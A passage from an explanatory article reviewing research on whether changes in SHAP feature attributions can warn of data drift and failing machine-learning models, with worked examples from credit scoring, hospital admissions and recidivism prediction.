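| Shapley value of x1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
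| Shapley value of x2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The model predicts 2 for both the old case (0.5, 1.5) and the new case (1.5, 0.5), but their Shapley values are (0, 0) and (1, −1). A chart of the predictions would show no change, but the detector's AUC would be 1.

The outcomes in this example still equal x1 + x2 plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before. The explanations have changed completely, but an alarm based on them would wrongly signal that the model is failing. The example also works only if the model continues the sum beyond its training range. With boosted trees, every new case would lie beyond the last threshold for both features and get the same prediction, about 2. A chart of the predictions would then show the change immediately.

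### What the detector adds to a test of the inputs

If the model and the reference data stay fixed, an attribution depends only on the input. The distribution of attributions can therefore change only when the inputs change, and monitoring attributions gives no more information about outcomes than monitoring the inputs. Its advantage is that it is unaffected by input changes that don't affect the model.

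Mougan and colleagues demonstrate this with a model trained to predict the product of two features. When they shifted a third feature that had no effect on the outcome, a test of the inputs detected the change, but the distributions of the predictions and SHAP values stayed the same. Similarly, a bank that monitored attributions would get no alarm when a detail that its model doesn't use changed.

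For the same reason, the detector can't detect concept shift. If households with the same details start to default twice as often, their inputs, predictions and attributions all stay the same. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this or predict a loss of accuracy.

Attributions can help describe concept shift once outcomes arrive, because the analyst can train a second model on the new data and compare its explanations with the first model's. In one simulation, the outcome changed from x1² × x2 to x1 × x2². The distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and the two models' predictions stayed the same, but the SHAP values differed.

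Two experiments with boosted-tree models compared the detector with other monitors as a shift in the data grew. In the first, two features became more correlated. In the second, a model trained on data from one ethnic group received more and more cases from another. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's score and the size of the shift.

| Monitor | Growing correlation | Growing share of a new group |
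|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Attributions had only a small advantage over predictions. Their large advantage over the input classifier in the first experiment was probably due to the use of logistic regression as the detector. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so it can't detect a new correlation between two features that each look the same as before. The outcome depended on the product of those features, and SHAP gives each of them half of the product, so a logistic regression could detect the correlation from the attributions. A more flexible classifier could have found the same pattern in the inputs.

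The figures also measure only how well a score follows the size of a shift, not whether the model makes more mistakes when the score is high.

The detector's dependence on the model is more useful for diagnosis. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared its explanations for that data with its explanations for 2018 data from several places. The explanations for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of people's place of birth, and those for California differed least. For another model, which predicted long commutes from partly different features, the explanations for Kansas differed most. A shift between the same two populations can therefore affect one model but hardly affect another.

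### Monitoring the ranking of features

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a simpler alarm in Amazon's commercial monitoring service. It ranks the features by their average attribution in the training data and again in the new data, then calculates

NDCG = Σᵢ [a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / Σᵢ [a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)].

Here fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the features in position i of the old and new rankings, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the ranking has not changed, and the service raises an alarm if the score falls below 0.9.

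Suppose a bank's model uses three features, with average attributions of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for the instalment and 0.2 for payment history. After a rate rise, the instalment overtakes income as the most important feature. The score is 0.715/0.789, or 0.906, which does not trigger the alarm. If the ranking of all three features reversed, the score would be 0.81, which would trigger it.

The score is also unaffected by any change, however large, that leaves the order intact. In the two experiments above, Mougan and colleagues found that it followed the size of the shift less closely than their own detector did, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.81. In tests on real data, it tended to stop rising once the new group made up 20% to 40% of cases. Nigenda and colleagues suggest that changed attributions can be an early sign of lower accuracy, but their quantitative tests cover retraining, the cost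 of collecting data and changes in bias, not this alarm.

### Emergency admissions during Covid-19

A hospital study provides some evidence from a real shift. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained boosted trees on 40,309 visits from before the pandemic to predict which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton, England, would admit. The AUC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 later visits before the first national lockdown to 0.826 on 4,726 visits after it began.

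The study tracked each feature's share of the total SHAP importance from week to week, because the admission rate rose during the pandemic and would have made the raw SHAP values larger even if the features' relative importance had not changed. The shares of respiration rate, mode of arrival and a detailed category of symptoms rose before and during the lockdown. These attributions changed before the loss of accuracy was clear, since the model's AUC had not fallen by a statistically significant amount in the first weeks of the pandemic.

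But the importance of respiration rate had a similar peak in December 2019, possibly because of flu, and the model's performance remained stable then. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this feature became more important would have given one early warning and one false alarm. Duckworth and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold, so we can't tell from their study how often such a monitor would be right. Research on drift in this kind of model is still scarce, according to *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*.

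The attributions were more clearly useful for finding out what had changed. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, and staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients. At first, the hospital's records had no category for Covid-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in another field. As a result, the importance of both fields to the model changed.

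Duckworth and colleagues also propose that if accuracy falls while the SHAP shares stay stable, the cause is concept drift. That inference is too strong, because accuracy could also fall if more patients came from a group for which the model makes more mistakes, and this could happen without changing any feature's average share. Measuring accuracy also requires outcomes, which a hospital has within hours but a mortgage lender must wait longer to see.

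### Which changes would increase the model's errors?

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object that a changed attribution does not show whether a model has become worse, or why. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, assigns the expected increase in error to individual features.

It first pairs new cases with old ones using optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. It then assumes each new case will have the same outcome as the old case it is paired with. Finally, it changes the old case's features to the new case's values in every possible combination and calculates how much each change adds to the estimated error.

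Suppose a new household's partner repaid its loan, so the method assumes that the new household will repay too. If the error is the predicted probability of default, the model might give these results:

| Features with their new values | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Instalment | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.25 |
| Instalment and income | 0.50 |

The new instalment adds 0.10 to the error if it changes first and 0.25 if it changes second, an average of 0.175. The new income adds an average of 0.125. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.30. These averages are Shapley values again, but they divide up an increase in error instead of a prediction.

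The result depends on the assumption about outcomes. If the higher instalment causes the household to default, the model's risk score should have risen, and the method has counted an improvement as a loss. Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of paired cases differ by at most ε, and the error lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average error is within 2ε of the true one. If the default risk of otherwise matching households rose from 10% to 30%, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.4. The assumption is much more plausible for a dirty camera lens, which changes a picture of a digit without changing which digit it is.

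They also tested whether the features whose attributions changed most are the ones that cause the damage. They added artificial faults such as fog and scratches to four sets of images, then undid the fault in parts of each image and measured how much the model recovered. Their method's scores correlated with the actual recovery at 0.25 to 0.82. The plain difference between old and new attributions correlated with it at −0.01 to 0.32, with most values close to zero.

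Neither approach did well on tables of data, which are closer to a bank's records. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. In seven of eight tests, their method's scores correlated at 0.12 or less with the damage to individual predictions. The correlation for the plain difference in attributions never exceeded 0.10.

### Does the alarm come before the failure?

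*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) measures how much warning a model's explanations give that it is failing. The models in the study classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as accounts joined by payments. An explanation scores each link by its importance to the model's prediction.

Each simulation ran for 130 steps. A graph in the positive class could contain two patterns, A and B, and the model could learn to recognise it from either. The researchers changed the graphs in several ways and recorded when the explanations triggered an alarm and when the coverage of the model's prediction sets fell below its target. The lead is the number of steps between the alarm and the fall in coverage. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and simulated each kind of change 30 times.

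The researchers' original monitor measures how much importance the link types that used to matter most have lost. It failed when they rerouted A's links through new points, so they added a second monitor that measures how importance moves between link types. The table shows either the median lead or how often the monitors raised an alarm.

| Change | Original monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
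| A's links gradually disappear | 9 steps | 14.5 steps |
| A's points gradually disappear | 13 steps | 13 steps |
| A's points disappear and irrelevant links appear | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| A's links move to new points | −14 steps | 8.5 steps |
| A and B collapse together | −1 step | 0 steps |
| Harmless new links | 0 of 30 runs | 1 of 10 new runs |
| More background links (covariate shift) | 0 of 30 runs | 29 of 30 runs |

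With both monitors, the median lead was 8 to 14.5 steps under gradual change, but there was no lead when both patterns collapsed suddenly. The result for rerouted links is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers designed the second monitor after seeing the first one fail.

In the last row, coverage collapsed in all 30 runs, but the original monitor gave no warning in any of them. The extra background links made the model's predictions worse without reducing the importance of A and B. The second monitor detected the change in 29 runs.

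### Why a warning needs a second pattern

Explanations can change before a model fails only if the model has another feature it can use. Suppose a credit model can recognise risky borrowers from either missed payments or heavy use of credit cards. If missed payments gradually disappear from the records, perhaps because lenders grant payment holidays, the attributions move towards card use while the predictions stay accurate. The model fails only when card use also stops identifying risky borrowers, and the lead is the time between the shift in attributions and that failure. A model that relied on missed payments alone would start to fail as soon as they disappeared.

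Szandala and Raczkowski tested this by removing pattern A from the original graphs and measuring each model's remaining accuracy. Of the 30 models, 18 kept at least 96% accuracy. When A's points disappeared, those 18 had a median lead of 29 steps, compared with −3.5 for the other 12. A bank could run the same check before deployment, but it would need to know which pattern would disappear.

The design of the simulations also contributed to the lead. In the gradual changes, the researchers damaged A first and began to damage B only after a pause, which a real shift may not include. The lead tended to be longer when more time passed between the start of the change and the failure, with a correlation of 0.79. Some correlation was inevitable, because an alarm caused by the change can't come before the change starts.

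Explanations also did not give the earliest warning. When the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it gave no false alarms on the harmless change, a simple measure of how many links each point had gave a median lead of 8 steps across all the harmful changes except the covariate shift, compared with 3 for the original explanation monitor. The simple measure also detected the covariate shift every time. Explanations were better at identifying changes that affected the patterns the model relied on.

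On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial two-stage drift, the original monitor had a median lead of 27 steps and no false alarms in 15 runs on unchanging data. Competing monitors had slightly longer leads, but each had two or three false alarms. None of the explanation monitors detected a real event in the same data, the sudden closure of a darknet market. Szandala and Raczkowski acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method on real harm that develops gradually.

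### When attributions stay the same and errors rise

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report the opposite problem. They trained a random forest on records of American criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend, then altered the age and race data. After the change, the forest wrongly labelled 70% of the people in a protected group who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, up from 38%. In the comparison group, the share rose from 10% to 36%. Age was not among SHAP's five most important features before or after the change, and Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP rankings would have missed the harm.

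This is a good argument against monitoring only a list of top features, but it doesn't show that the SHAP values stayed the same. Accuracy in the protected group fell by only about 4 percentage points, so the forest must also have correctly identified many more of the people who did reoffend, which means it predicted reoffending for far more people overall. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, their distribution must have changed too. A chart of the forest's predictions by group would have revealed the problem without any data on who reoffended.

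A simulated dataset gives a clearer example of a large drop in performance with no change in feature ranking. After Zafar and colleagues added noise to it, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but its five most important features stayed in the same order. With stronger changes to other data, the rankings often changed.

The artificial noise is a poor substitute for real drift. In one version, the researchers added an independent random number to each numerical feature; in the other, they multiplied each feature by a random number between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down. Both versions break the relationships between features and can create people unlike any in the records, yet they leave each person's outcome unchanged. If someone's recorded age changes from 25 to 40 but they still behave like a 25-year-old, the relation between recorded age and reoffending has changed as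 well. Zafar and colleagues call this covariate drift, but it is closer to an error in recording the data.

Their only test on natural drift used a survey of American household spending, with models trained on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested on data from 2020. A random forest's AUC was 0.014 lower on the 2020 data than on data from the training years, and its top five features stayed in the same order. A boosted-tree model's AUC was 0.027 lower, and only two of its top five features kept their positions. The rankings changed more for the model whose AUC fell more, but two models are far too few to establish a pattern.

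Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with other monitors, including a small decision tree fitted to the model's predictions on the new data. Their combined system raised an alarm in every test, even when the model's AUC had not changed, so the tests don't show that it can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Small trees can also differ between two samples of the same data, so a bank would need to know how much its tree normally varies before treating a difference as a warning.

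### A good alarm can be a poor explanation

An explanation can describe a model correctly without giving warning that the model is failing. After a pure concept shift, for example, a faithful attribution is still correct even though the model's predictions have become wrong.

An explanation can also be a useful warning without being true. Suppose a faulty explanation tool ignores the bank's model and always reports a household's ratio of instalment to income as the importance of its instalment. When interest rates rise, this ratio rises too, and the bank gets a timely warning. But the tool's output contains no information about the model, and it could badly mislead an applicant who relied on it.

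Szandala and Raczkowski found that the warning depends strongly on the kind of explanation. In one set of ten simulations, two methods that score the importance of links on a continuous scale raised the alarm a median of 24.5 and 22 steps before the model failed. A third method tested more directly what the model depends on, by deleting links and checking whether the prediction changed. Its alarm came 7 steps after the failure, because deleting a link has no visible effect while the model can still fall back on another pattern.

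A bank therefore has to test the two uses separately. It can check whether an explanation is true of the model by changing a household's details and running the model again. To check whether changes in explanations are a reliable alarm, it needs a record of many past shifts, both harmful and harmless, and their outcomes. A fall in measured fidelity needs the same test before the bank uses it as an alarm, because in Ozechi's fraud data the measure was also lower in later periods for detectors trained on more recent transactions.
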